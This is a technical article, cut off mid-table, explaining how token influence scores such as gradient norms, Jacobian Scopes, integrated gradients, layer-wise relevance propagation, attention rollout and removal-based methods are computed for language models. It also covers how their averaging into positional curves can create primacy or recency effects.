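# Token influence scores in long-context language models: measuring how far back information flows, and the positional bias of the measure

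## Long contexts and the question of how far back a model reads

A token influence score estimates how strongly one piece of an input text affects what a language model predicts at the end of that text. Researchers compute a score for every piece, plot the scores against position, and often interpret the curve as showing how far back the model draws information. That interpretation is disputed. The dispute matters in practice because commercial models now accept inputs as long as several novels, and an input's length is a poor guide to how much its early parts affect the prediction.

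### From text to prediction

A language model processes text as tokens, which may be single characters, fragments of words or whole words. According to Google's developer guide *Understand and count tokens*, a token is about four characters long, and 100 tokens make 60 to 80 English words. The model turns each token into an embedding, a long vector of numbers whose values it learned in training. The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer takes in and puts out one vector per position, so a text of 500 tokens remains a row of 500 vectors throughout. With each layer, the vectors come to hold more information about the surrounding text.

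The prediction comes from the final position, that is, from the vector above the last token of the input. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, write the whole network as a single function of the embeddings:

$$y = f(x_1, \ldots, x_T), \qquad z = Wy, \qquad p = \mathrm{softmax}(z)$$

Here $x_1$ to $x_T$ are the embeddings of the $T$ input tokens, and $y$ is the vector at the final position after the last layer. The matrix $W$ has one row for each token in the vocabulary, so $z$ has one number for each possible next token, and softmax turns these numbers into probabilities. The model picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. Early tokens can affect the choice of the next token only through $y$.

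In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, information moves between positions only through attention. At each layer the model computes three vectors from the vector at each position: a query, a key and a value. For position $t$ it compares the query with the keys of other positions, turns the comparisons into weights that add up to one, and sums the values in those proportions:

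$$\mathrm{out}_t = \sum_{s \le t} a_{t,s}\, v_s, \qquad a_{t,s} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_s / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{r \le t} \exp(q_t \cdot k_r / \sqrt{d})}$$

where $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The condition $s \le t$ is the causal mask: a token may draw only on itself and on earlier tokens. Without the mask, training would be pointless, since a model that is supposed to predict the next token could simply copy it. But the mask also makes positions unequal before any learning takes place. The first token can feed every later position, and the last token can feed only itself.

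A layer adds the result of attention to a position's vector rather than replacing the vector. The path that carries the old vector past the layer unchanged is called the residual connection. The last token's embedding can therefore reach $y$ through residual connections alone, while information from every other token must pass through attention at least once.

State space models dispense with this look back over all earlier tokens. They carry the past in a memory state of fixed size, which saves a great deal of memory on long inputs. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Bottlenecks of State Space Models*, give the general form:

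$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + \Delta_t b_t(x_t), \qquad y_t = c_t(h_t)$$

At each step the model multiplies the old state $h_{t-1}$ by $A_t$, adds a contribution from the new token, and computes its output from the new state. $\Delta_t$ sets how much of the new token's contribution enters. Mamba, a well-known model of this kind, computes these quantities from each token, so some tokens enter the state strongly and others barely. In Mamba language models the diagonal entries of $A_t$ lie strictly between 0 and 1, so whatever the state already holds shrinks at every step. If every entry were 0.99, a token's contribution would fall to about 37 percent of its original size after 100 steps and about 0.004 percent after 1,000.

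### Window, reach and use

The context window is the largest number of tokens that a model accepts at once. For the leading models in late 2026, it is about a million tokens, or 600,000 to 800,000 English words by Google's rule of thumb. Google gives 1,048,576 tokens for Gemini 4 Argon, covering the input, intermediate reasoning and answer together. OpenAI's specification page, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives 1,050,000, of which at most 922,000 may be input. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) lists one million, as does Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* for a Chinese model with open weights.

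The context window a user gets can differ from the advertised figure. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* lists a window of 500,000 tokens for Claude Fable 5 in the chat product and one million in Claude Code, its programming tool. On paid plans with code execution switched on, Claude also summarises earlier messages when a conversation approaches the limit. An early remark may then survive only as a phrase in a summary, so measurements on the model's input provide no information about the original wording.

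A model's architecture determines its reach, which is the part of the input from which at least one path leads to the output. In a transformer whose layers all attend to everything earlier, reach equals the whole input. Many models save computation by limiting attention in some layers. In a sliding-window layer, each token attends only to nearby tokens, so the computation for attention grows in proportion to the length of the text instead of its square. Google's *Gemma 4 31B*, the model card for a family of open models, describes one member with 30 layers, a context of 256,000 tokens and a sliding window of 1,024. *Primers • Gemma 4* explains that the family interleaves sliding-window layers with global ones that cover the entire context, and that the last layer is always global.

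The global layers matter because local layers alone would reach only a small part of the context window. If all 30 layers were local, the final position in the top layer could look back 1,023 tokens. The vectors at those positions would contain information from up to another 1,023 tokens back, through the layer below, and so on down the stack. After 30 layers, the reach would be about 30,700 tokens, or 12 percent of the window. The model would still accept tokens in the other 88 percent, but they could not affect the next word. Adding a single global layer would remove this limit.

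Use is the part of the input that actually changes the output, and it can fall well short of reach. In a state space model, every earlier token has a path to the output, because repeated multiplication by numbers above zero never gives exactly zero. Wang and colleagues still found a large loss in practice. They ran a needle test, in which the model has to retrieve one relevant statement hidden in a long document. The statement was false, so the model could not supply it from its training. Mamba-Codestral-7B, which takes inputs of up to 256,000 tokens, did well when the statement was near the end of the document and worse when it was near the beginning. The accuracy of Mistral-7B, a transformer, stayed stable wherever the statement was.

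How much context a model uses depends on the text as well as on the model. Almost any model will predict "Ocean" after "the Pacific", even without earlier text. *Short-Context Dominance* (2025) defines a measure called the minimal context length. For texts whose next token the model predicts correctly, this is the smallest number of most recent tokens from which the model still ranks that token first, with a probability more than 0.2 above the runner-up's. The measure shows how much context is enough for the prediction, but not how much the model uses when it has the whole text. For example, if a character's name occurs on page 1 and again on page 90, the second mention may be enough for the prediction, but the first may still affect it.

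### The influence score in words

A competent model will continue the invented text "Ilse hid the key. It rained all week, the roof leaked and nobody came up the road. The key was hidden by" with "Ilse". Changing the first word to "Omar" should change the prediction to match, while changing the weather should leave it the same.

An influence score is meant to measure this difference with one number per token, usually without changing any words. Liu and colleagues define their score as the largest shift that a very small change to a token's embedding can cause in a chosen feature of the output, such as the number that the model assigns to the candidate word "Ilse".

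If we count each word as one token and ignore punctuation, the text has 22 positions. The name is at position 1, which is 21 positions before the last. The shares below are made up, but they are the kind of result one would hope for.

| Stretch of text | Positions | Share of total influence |
|---|---|---|
| "Ilse" | 1 | 30% |
| "hid the key" | 2–4 | 14% |
| "It rained … up the road" | 5–17 | 13% |
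| "The key was" | 18–20 | 13% |
| "hidden by" | 21–22 | 30% |

The influence score starts at 30 percent, drops below 5, stays at 1 percent through thirteen words about bad weather, and rises to 15 percent for each of the last two words. "Ilse," at the start, scores high because it determines which name comes next, while "hidden by," at the end, scores high because it determines that the next word is a name. Because the score measures both kinds of influence, a high score near the end doesn't show that the answer was there.

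The curve for a single text is jagged, with peaks wherever that text has its names and verbs. To describe the model rather than the text, researchers average the curves over many texts. The spike at "Ilse" disappears in the average because other texts have their decisive words elsewhere, leaving only what varies with position. Two common patterns are primacy, which is raised influence of the earliest tokens, and recency, which is raised influence of the latest.

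### What people want the curves for

Token influence scores can help explain individual answers. Liu and colleagues gave a small version of Llama 3.2, an open model from Meta, sentences about a person's politics. They traced the prediction "liberal" to the word "Columbia" and the prediction "conservative" to the words "the South", which suggests a political stereotype that was not apparent from the answer alone. They also had the model continue series of numbers, and scored each earlier number by its influence on the model's confidence. For a chaotic system with recurring patterns, the influential stretches resembled the most recent one, even when they lay far back. For Brownian motion, a random walk with no such patterns, the early numbers had little influence. Since the model was the same in both cases, the difference in influence must come from the input.

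Influence scores are also used to compare architectures. Wang and colleagues plotted the logarithm of the influence score against distance for Mamba models of several sizes and found a roughly straight decline, which means that influence falls by about the same factor with each further token. The decline was present before training and persisted throughout it, which makes it harder to treat a falling curve as evidence of what a model has learned about language.

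Influence curves might also help developers choose training data. To train a model to handle long inputs, they need documents whose late passages depend on early ones. A file of a thousand unrelated news items is long but lacks that dependence, and influence scores are one conceivable way to tell such a file from a book.

All three purposes are limited in practice because computing scores like those of Liu and colleagues requires access to a model's weights, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish for their leading models. Liu and colleagues did their case studies on models with one and three billion parameters, while Kimi K3, whose weights are open, has 2.8 trillion. Anyone who applies a curve from the small models to the large ones assumes that its shape does not depend much on size or training.

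Influence curves can be interpreted in three ways, and each may be partly right about a given curve. The most direct interpretation is that the curve shows how far back the model draws information, so a low stretch marks text with little effect on the prediction. A second is that the shape comes mostly from the architecture, whose mask, residual connections or decaying state would produce much the same curve whatever the text contained and whatever the model had learned. A third is that the scoring method assigns influence to the wrong positions, so the scores do not match what the output depends on.

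## How the influence of one token is computed

Researchers score a token's influence in three main ways: they differentiate the model's output, trace its attention weights, or remove text and run the model again. These methods can give very different results for the same model and text, so an influence curve is hard to interpret without knowing which score it plots and for which output.

### The gradient norm

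The most common score is the gradient norm. It starts from one number in the output, for example a candidate word's logit, its raw score before softmax. The gradient of that logit with respect to a token's embedding is a list of derivatives, one for each number in the embedding. Each derivative gives the rate at which the logit changes as that number changes. The score is the length of the list, taken as a vector:

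$$s_t = \left\| \frac{\partial z_c}{\partial x_t} \right\|_2$$

where $z_c$ is the logit of candidate word $c$ and $x_t$ the embedding of token $t$.

One forward pass and one backward pass yield the scores of all tokens. The forward pass runs the model and stores its intermediate results. The backward pass then applies the chain rule from the chosen logit down through the layers to the embeddings, which gives derivatives for every position. Training works the same way but also computes derivatives for the model's weights, which scoring can skip. For one short translation prompt, Liu and colleagues measured 0.069 seconds for the forward pass and 0.027 seconds for the backward pass on a single graphics card.

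If an embedding moves by a small distance $\varepsilon$, the logit changes by at most $\varepsilon$ times the score, which is the gradient norm. The change is that large only when the embedding moves along the gradient, and the point it reaches will almost never be the embedding of a real token. The score therefore measures sensitivity to tiny changes that nobody could make by editing the text. Swapping "Ilse" for "Omar" moves the embedding much farther, so the score may not predict the effect.

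A toy model shows the arithmetic. It reads three tokens from the story of the hidden key, "Ilse", "rained" and "by", and it can continue only with "Ilse" or "the". Each embedding has two numbers. The model multiplies each embedding by a matrix and adds up the results, which are the two logits:

$$\begin{pmatrix} z_{\text{Ilse}} \\ z_{\text{the}} \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 4 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 2 \\ 6 & 8 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} -1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 5 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

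Softmax turns these logits into a probability of 95 percent for "Ilse". Each matrix holds the derivatives of the logit for "Ilse" in its top row and of the logit for "the" in its bottom row. The first token therefore has a gradient norm of $\sqrt{3^2 + 4^2} = 5$ for the "Ilse" logit.

| Output number | "Ilse" | "rained" | "by" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit of "Ilse" | 5 (62.5%) | 1 (12.5%) | 2 (25%) |
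| Logit of "the" | 1 (8%) | 1 (8%) | 10 (83%) |
| Difference of the two logits | 4.2 (33%) | 0 (0%) | 8.5 (67%) |

Even how length is measured affects the shares. In *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) try both the sum of the absolute derivatives and the square of the length. Squaring the length would raise the first token's share in the top row from 62.5 to 83 percent.

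### Why the choice of output number matters

The model and the text are the same in every row of the table. "Ilse" has the highest influence score for the logit of "Ilse", while "by" has the highest score for the logit of "the", by a wide margin.

The scores for "rained" show a problem with measuring influence on single logits. The matrix for "rained" has two equal rows, so any change to the token's embedding moves both logits by the same amount. This shift doesn't affect the softmax output, because adding a constant to every logit multiplies every exponential by the same factor, which cancels. The token therefore scores 1 for either word, even though no change to its embedding can alter the toy model's prediction.

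In *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) make the general point that adding the same function of the input to all logits leaves every probability unchanged but can give the gradients of individual logits any shape. They conclude that the gradient of a single logit means nothing by itself. Trained networks still tend to have orderly logit gradients. Experiments on image classifiers in the same paper suggest that this is because the logits also contain a rough estimate of how probable the input is. The gradients became more informative when training improved that estimate. An orderly pattern may therefore partly describe the input rather than the choice between candidate words.

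Taking the difference between two logits avoids the problem, because whatever they share cancels. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (2022) uses this idea to define a set of scores for explaining why the model prefers one word to a named alternative. In the toy model, "rained" now correctly scores zero.

Another remedy is to differentiate the logarithm of the word's probability, which a common shift also leaves alone. But this gradient shrinks as the model becomes certain:

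$$\nabla \log p_c = (1 - p_c)\Big(\nabla z_c - \sum_{i \neq c} q_i \nabla z_i\Big), \qquad q_i = \frac{p_i}{1 - p_c}$$

The bracket compares the word's own logit with a weighted average of the other words' logits. The factor in front goes to zero as $p_c$ approaches one. Oh and Schuler (2023) warn in *Token-wise Decomposition of Autoregressive Language Model Hidden States for Analyzing Model Predictions* that gradient norms therefore understate the importance of every context token when the model predicts the next word confidently.

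The factor is the same for every token in a text, so it doesn't change the shares. In the toy model it is about 0.05, and the shares stay at 33, 0 and 67 percent. It does affect averages of raw scores over several texts. Other things being equal, a text whose next word has a probability of 99.9 percent would count a hundredth as much as one at 90 percent. To avoid this, one can either normalise each text's scores before averaging or differentiate the log-odds, $\log(p_c/(1-p_c))$, whose gradient is the bracket alone. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) derives the same contrast for a related task, tracing predictions back to training data.

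### Jacobian Scopes

Liu and colleagues put these choices into a single formula. They start from $y$, the vector at the final position, and write

$$\text{Influence}_t = \| v^{\mathsf T} J_t \|_2, \qquad J_t = \frac{\partial y}{\partial x_t}$$

The Jacobian $J_t$ is the matrix of derivatives of $y$ with respect to token $t$'s embedding. The vector $v$ is the direction in which the researcher wants to measure changes in $y$. Computing the whole Jacobian takes one backward pass for each number in $y$, or thousands for a large model. Differentiating the single number $v^{\mathsf T} y$, with $v$ fixed, takes only one pass.

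The first version, Semantic Scope, sets $v$ to the row of the output matrix $W$ for the target word. This gives the ordinary gradient norm of that word's logit, which has the weakness that Srinivas and Fleuret describe.

Fisher Scope is meant for the whole predicted distribution. The natural measure of change here is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the old and new probabilities, which is zero if they are identical and positive otherwise. That makes the unchanged input the lowest point of a valley. The slope at the bottom is zero in every direction, so a gradient norm of the KL divergence would be zero for every token in every text. Differences between tokens appear only in how steeply the valley curves upwards:

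$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, \delta^{\mathsf T} J_t^{\mathsf T} F J_t\, \delta, \qquad F = W^{\mathsf T}\big(\mathrm{diag}(p) - p p^{\mathsf T}\big) W$$

Here $\delta$ is the small change to the embedding, and $F$, the Fisher information matrix, measures how strongly the probabilities respond when $y$ moves in any given direction. Although the formula is second-order, the only derivatives of the network it needs are those in the Jacobian. The network's second derivatives, which would take far more computation, drop out because the slope of the KL divergence is zero at the starting point.

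The average effect of small random changes to token $t$ is proportional to $\sum_i \lambda_i \| u_i^{\mathsf T} J_t \|^2$, where the $u_i$ are the eigenvectors of $F$ and the $\lambda_i$ are their eigenvalues. Fisher Scope keeps only the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue and sets $v = u_1$. In a Llama model with one billion parameters, this direction accounted for about 37 percent of the total sensitivity on average. Using 256 directions required 256 times as many backward passes and made the scores only slightly more faithful. In the toy model, $u_1$ points along the difference of the two logits, so Fisher Scope gives the same shares as the last row of the table. Common shifts do not affect its scores, because $F$ maps them to zero.

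Temperature Scope scores a token's effect on the model's confidence. It sets $v$ to $y$ divided by its length. If $y$ grows longer without changing direction, all logits grow in proportion and the distribution becomes more peaked. But $y$ can also grow longer in a way that adds the same amount to every logit, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. In the toy model, the shares are 43, 11 and 46 percent, and the 11 percent for "rained" comes from such a change.

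### From sensitivity to contribution

A gradient norm describes what would happen if an embedding changed. It does not describe what the embedding contributes as it stands. For that purpose, gradient × input takes the dot product of the two:

$$s_t = \frac{\partial z_c}{\partial x_t} \cdot x_t$$

In the toy model, the three tokens contribute 2, 1 and 2 to the logit of "Ilse", which add up to 5. They contribute 3, 0 and 0 to the difference between the two logits. The last token, "by", contributes nothing to the difference because its embedding adds 2 to both logits. It still has 67 percent of the gradient norm, because a small change to its embedding could change the difference more than an equally small change to any other token's. Both results are correct, but a curve of gradient norms for this model would show strong recency, while a curve of contributions to the difference would be zero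 everywhere except at the first token.

Researchers use the name for two quantities. Arras and colleagues take the dot product, in which positive and negative terms cancel. Liu and colleagues multiply the two lists entry by entry and take the length of the result, so nothing cancels. For "Ilse" and its own logit, the products are 6 and −4, so the dot product is 2 and the length is 7.2.

Gradient × input gives exact contributions only if the output responds to the embeddings in a straight line. Suppose a logit rises from 0 to 1 as an embedding grows from zero to half its strength, and then stays flat. At full strength the gradient is zero, and so is gradient × input, although the logit would lose 1 without the token. Integrated gradients, introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), handles this case by averaging the gradients along a path from a neutral baseline to the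 real input. With a baseline of all zeros:

$$\mathrm{IG}_t = x_t \cdot \int_0^1 \frac{\partial z_c}{\partial x_t}(\alpha X)\, d\alpha$$

where $\alpha X$ is the whole text with every embedding scaled down by the factor $\alpha$. In the example the slope is 2 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so the average is 1 and the token receives the full effect. The scores always add up to the difference between the output for the text and the output for the baseline.

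This property and a few other reasonable requirements single out integrated gradients from a wider class of methods. But *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that each such proof fixes the class of methods and the straight path in advance. The path is a weakness for language models because, near its start, the model receives an almost blank text, unlike anything in its training. Liu and colleagues found that gradients there were large and fell mostly on the earliest tokens, which then dominated the sum. In their example about a person's politics, Semantic Scope had picked out the word "Columbia", but integrated gradients scored it far below the opening of the sentence. Integrated gradients also required 20 gradient computations instead of one.

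Liu and colleagues compared all these scores in a removal test. They used 1,000 passages from LAMBADA, a set of stories whose last word depends on broad context, and 1,000 from IWSLT2017, a set of German talks with English translations. For each score, they replaced the highest-scoring 5, 10 and 20 percent of embeddings with zeros and recorded the fall in the log-probability of the correct next token. The six models had between one and four billion parameters and came from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. In 10 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, the best Scope caused a significantly larger fall than the better of gradient × input and integrated gradients. One of the other two comparisons was inconclusive, and in the other integrated gradients caused the larger fall.

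The leads were often small. For the three-billion-parameter Llama model on LAMBADA, the combined fall was 1.17 for Fisher Scope, 1.12 for gradient × input, 0.69 for integrated gradients and 0.23 for tokens chosen at random. The comparison also slightly favours the Scopes, because it takes the best of three Scopes but the best of only two competing scores from the same results. Integrated gradients did best only on translations with the larger Gemma model, and it lost that lead when Liu and colleagues inserted padding tokens instead of zeros. Still, Fisher and Temperature Scopes usually matched or beat the scores that start from the correct word, even though they don't use that word.

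Which gradient score performs better also depends on the task. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) compared several scores on Llama-3.1-8B by masking tokens, using a combined measure where higher is better. On one task, the plain gradient reached 10.8 and gradient × input reached 8.7. On another, the plain gradient reached −3.3 and gradient × input reached 29.2.

### Passing the output back layer by layer

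Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the output itself among the tokens, instead of using its derivatives. It starts with the logit at the top of the network and passes it down layer by layer. Each unit's share, called its relevance, is split among the units below in proportion to what they added to its value. If a unit has the value 6 because two inputs added 4 and 2, they receive two thirds and one third of its relevance. Apart from what goes to the model's constant bias terms, the tokens' scores add up to the logit. LRP takes about as much computation as a gradient, and Arras and colleagues show that one can compute it as gradient × input on a slightly modified model.

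Attention multiplies weights by value vectors, and relevance is harder to divide between the factors of a product than between the terms of a sum. One version of LRP treats the attention weights as constants and gives all the relevance to the values, so it leaves out any influence a token has by redirecting attention. In the story of the key, the words "the key was hidden by" presumably help the model find the first sentence through the queries, not the values. A later version, AttnLRP, splits the relevance equally between the two factors, so some of it also reaches the queries and keys.

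Splitting the score of a product equally between its two factors makes the results depend on the order of multiplication. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows this with the product of 2, 3 and 4. If the network computes (2 × 3) × 4, the output of 24 splits into 12 for the 4 and 12 for the pair, so the three numbers score 6, 6 and 12. If it computes 2 × (3 × 4), they score 12, 6 and 6. In both cases, setting any one of the factors to zero lowers the output by 24. On BERT, an older model that reads text in both directions, You and colleagues found that the version with constant attention weights matched the effects of removal better than AttnLRP did. AttnLRP had done better in earlier tests that inserted or deleted many tokens in order of their scores.

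State space models need their own rules. Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024) found in *MambaLRP* that plain gradient × input scores in Mamba were far from adding up to the output. For example, a gate that multiplies two signals doubled the relevance passing through it. Their method halves that relevance and treats the quantities that control the memory state as constants, so the scores add up almost exactly. As with constant attention weights, the scores then leave out a token's effect on which other information the model keeps or discards.

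### Following the attention weights

Attention weights need no backward pass, but the weights of one layer say little about the input tokens. Above the first layer, each vector already mixes information from several of them. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout to trace the mixture back to the input:

$$A_\ell = \tfrac{1}{2} W_\ell + \tfrac{1}{2} I, \qquad R = A_L A_{L-1} \cdots A_1$$

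$W_\ell$ is the matrix of attention weights in layer $\ell$, averaged over its attention heads (the parallel units that each compute their own weights), and $I$ is the identity matrix, which represents the residual connection. The last row of $R$ gives each token's share at the final position. Halving both terms keeps the shares in each row adding up to one, but it also assumes that the old vector and the attention output always count equally. Other researchers have used measured weights instead.

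Consider a toy model with two identical layers. In each, "by" gives attention weights of 0.2 to "Ilse", 0.3 to "rained" and 0.5 to itself, while "rained" divides its attention equally between "Ilse" and itself. After mixing in the identity, "by" takes 0.1 from "Ilse", 0.15 from "rained" and 0.75 from itself, and "rained" takes 0.25 from "Ilse". "Ilse" can reach the final position by three paths:

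- It can stay in place in the first layer and move to "by" in the second, for a share of 0.1.
- It can move to "by" in the first layer and stay there, for 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.075.
- It can go through "rained", for 0.15 × 0.25 = 0.0375.

Its total is about 0.21. Rollout adds up such paths through every layer, and their number grows very quickly with the text's length and the model's depth.

Rollout omits the feed-forward layers, which transform each position's vector between rounds of attention. It also omits the value vectors, so a token with a high attention weight counts heavily even if it has little to pass on. Its scores are the same for every candidate word, because the formula doesn't use the model's output numbers. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore uses "influence" to mean only what the rollout matrix encodes, not what happens to the model's vectors.

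Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a small six-layer model trained to predict whether a missing verb is singular or plural. They replaced input words one at a time with an "unknown" token and ranked the words by the effect. At the top layer, the rank correlation with these effects was 0.71 for rollout and 0.29 for raw attention weights. But in a larger model that judged the sentiment of film reviews, rollout's correlation with gradients was only 0.13. Neither model had a causal mask, and Abnar and Zuidema warned that such a mask would bias rollout towards the first tokens unless researchers corrected for it.

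Attention weights are also difficult to store for long inputs. For a million tokens, each attention head has a matrix with a trillion entries, half of them zero. Fast implementations of attention avoid storing this matrix.

Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, repaired some of these omissions with a method called ALTI. For each position $i$ they compute the vector $T_{ij}$ that token $j$ adds to the output of attention. This vector depends on the values as well as the weights, and for $j = i$ it includes the residual connection. They then measure how close each vector comes to the full output $y_i$:

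$$c_{ij} \propto \max\big(0,\; \| y_i \|_1 - \| y_i - T_{ij} \|_1 \big)$$

The closer a token's vector lies to the output, the higher its share, so a token with a large attention weight still gets little or nothing if its vector points elsewhere. ALTI normalises the shares and multiplies the matrices across layers, as rollout does. The residual connection's share also depends on its vector instead of being fixed at half. In tests on three BERT-type models, removing the tokens ALTI ranked highest lowered the predicted probability more than removing those ranked highest by gradient scores, especially for longer reviews.

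ALTI still omits the feed-forward layers and takes the attention weights as given. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) presents ALTI-Logit, a successor for GPT-style models that does score contributions to a particular word's logit. But according to Arras and colleagues, it attributes the output of the feed-forward layers to the final position without tracing it back to earlier tokens. If those layers process information from page 1, the score for page 1 leaves out that contribution.

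### Removing the token

The most direct score is leave-one-out, which removes a token and measures the change in the output:

$$\mathrm{LOO}_t = f(X) - f(X_{\setminus t})$$

where $f$ is the chosen output number and $X_{\setminus t}$ is the text without token $t$. The score needs no assumptions about what happens inside the model, so brackets and bookkeeping rules cannot affect it. The obstacle is cost. A text of 1,000 tokens requires 1,000 additional forward passes, while a gradient norm requires a single backward pass. For a million tokens, leave-one-out would take a million passes over almost the whole text.

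A token can be removed in several ways. Deleting it shifts all later tokens by one position. Replacing its embedding with zeros or a padding token keeps the positions but inserts something the model rarely or never saw mid-sentence during training, so the measured change mixes the loss of the token's information with the effect of an unusual input. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) tests attribution scores with counterfactual texts instead of texts with tokens deleted or blanked out.

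Leave-one-out also misses redundancy. If the story named Ilse twice, removing either mention might change almost nothing, so both would get low scores even though the prediction depends on having one of them. When the output depends on a combination of tokens, leave-one-out overstates their influence. In the product 2 × 3 × 4, setting any factor to zero lowers the output by 24, so the three scores add up to 72 for an output of 24.

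Oh and Schuler developed a method similar to removal that takes less computation. They split the logits exactly into one part for each input token, plus a remainder for the model's bias terms. Subtracting a token's part and applying softmax again gives a prediction without its contribution, and a single forward pass provides the parts for all tokens. In a small language model, the scores correlated only weakly with attention weights and gradient norms. They do not exactly match removal scores, because the attention weights and the slopes of the feed-forward layers are still those computed from the full text, and actually removing a token could change them.

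Some newer scores combine these families of methods. In *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, Pramanik, Bastian and Maliha (2026) combine second-order sensitivity, the information lost when a token is masked, and a component that tracks influence across layers. They report more faithful scores than existing methods, but masking requires some of the extra computation that removal does.

Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, spread that cost over many texts. Their method, AT2, learns to predict the effects of removal from attention weights. It relies on differences between attention heads. When a model answered a question about a kicker's shortest field goal, one head attended to the three distances in the match report, while others attended to apparently unrelated words. A plain average over the heads blurs this signal. AT2 gives each head its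 own coefficient:

$$s_j = \sum_{\ell, h} \theta_{\ell h}\, a_{\ell h}(j)$$

Here $a_{\ell h}(j)$ is the attention from head $h$ in layer $\ell$ to source $j$, averaged over the tokens of the answer. A source can be a token or a whole sentence.

To learn the coefficients $\theta_{\ell h}$, Cohen-Wang and colleagues randomly removed sources from each of 2,000 examples 32 times, dropping each source with probability one half. They then chose the coefficients so that the summed scores of the remaining sources tracked the probability of the original answer. This took about 64,000 forward passes, but it only has to be done once per model. Scoring a new answer was more than twice as fast as a forward pass and eight times as fast as a backward pass.

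In tests on three models with up to eight billion parameters, AT2 predicted the effects of removal better than gradient norms or averaged attention did. It performed about as well as methods that make many fresh removals for every text. Coefficients from a general set of examples worked nearly as well as coefficients from the task at hand, so they seem to capture something stable about the heads. On questions that required two passages out of several, keeping only the highest-scoring passages improved the models' answers.

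AT2 inherits the weaknesses of its training signal. It was trained on texts with about half their sources missing, and it assumes that the effects of sources add up, so it cannot represent cases where either of two mentions of a name would be enough. It also uses only the direct attention from the answer to each source. If the model had already copied Ilse's name into the vector at a later word, and the answer attended to that word, "Ilse" could get a low score.

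## From token scores to a curve over positions

One text gives one row of influence scores. A published curve usually combines hundreds of rows, so researchers have to decide how much to weight each text, whether to convert scores into shares, how to line up texts of different lengths, and how wide to make the position bins. Any of these decisions can produce a slope or peak that the individual rows lack, or flatten one they have in common.

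### Averaging before or after normalising

Write $g_j(x)$ for the raw score of the token at position $j$ in text $x$. Normalising divides each score by the text's total:

$$p_j(x) = \frac{g_j(x)}{S(x)}, \qquad S(x) = \sum_k g_k(x)$$

The shares $p_j(x)$ of a text then add up to one. Researchers can normalise each text and average the shares, or average the raw scores and normalise once at the end. A made-up example with two texts of three tokens gives quite different curves:

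| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text A, raw scores | 4 | 2 | 14 |
| Text B, raw scores | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Text A, shares | 20% | 10% | 70% |
| Text B, shares | 60% | 10% | 30% |
| Normalise, then average | 40% | 10% | 50% |
| Average, then normalise | 22% | 10% | 68% |

The scores of text A add up to 20 and those of text B to 1, so text A counts twenty times as much in the last row. Averaging first always gives a weighted mean of the shares, with each text's total as its weight:

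$$\frac{\sum_x g_j(x)}{\sum_x S(x)} = \frac{\sum_x S(x)\, p_j(x)}{\sum_x S(x)}$$

The two rules agree at a position if its share of a text's total is uncorrelated with that total across texts. Token 2 has 10 percent in both texts, so the rules agree there.

Papers differ in whether they normalise or average first. Qin, Feng and Van Durme (2022), in *The NLP Task Effectiveness of Long-Range Transformers*, normalised first. They studied XLNet, which reads a document in segments and keeps a memory of the earlier ones. The task was to judge whether a document supports a statement. For each of 128 documents, they divided the gradient norms by the document's total, then averaged the shares at each token index. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, averaged first, over 1,000 web texts for each of ten models with 3 to 176 billion parameters.

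The order could matter a good deal for the score that Herasimchyk and colleagues use. They differentiate the probability $p$ of the model's top-ranked next word, and that gradient contains the factor $p(1-p)$. As with the log-probability, texts whose next word is nearly certain contribute very little to the curve, so it mostly describes texts where the model's prediction was uncertain. If the model draws on more distant text in such cases than when it is completing "the Pacific", the curve will overstate the influence of distant text on a typical prediction.

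Normalising first gives equal weight to texts in which hardly any token matters. Their tiny scores may be little more than noise, but dividing by a tiny total turns them into full-sized shares. Averaging first is therefore easier to defend when the raw score has a meaningful unit, such as the change in log-probability after a removal. It then measures each position's total influence across the collection, while normalising first measures how influence is divided in an average text. Another option is to average the logarithms of the scores. A text's overall scale then adds the same constant at every position, so it doesn't affect the shares, which in the example above come to 38, 11 and 51 percent. This method fails if any score is exactly zero.

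Some researchers do not normalise the scores. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026), for example, plots the raw mean gradient norm at each distance. The shape of such a curve is meaningful, but its height is hard to compare between models. If one model has embeddings twice as long as another's and weights that compensate, its gradients are half as large, even though both models make the same predictions.

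### Why shares thin out in longer texts

Scores that add up to one must shrink on average as a text grows. Suppose a text has 60 relevant tokens that score 1 each, and distractors that score 0.02 each. Adding distractors changes none of these scores:

| | 500 distractors | 10,000 distractors |
|---|---|---|
| Total score of the relevant tokens | 60 | 60 |
| Total score of the distractors | 10 | 200 |
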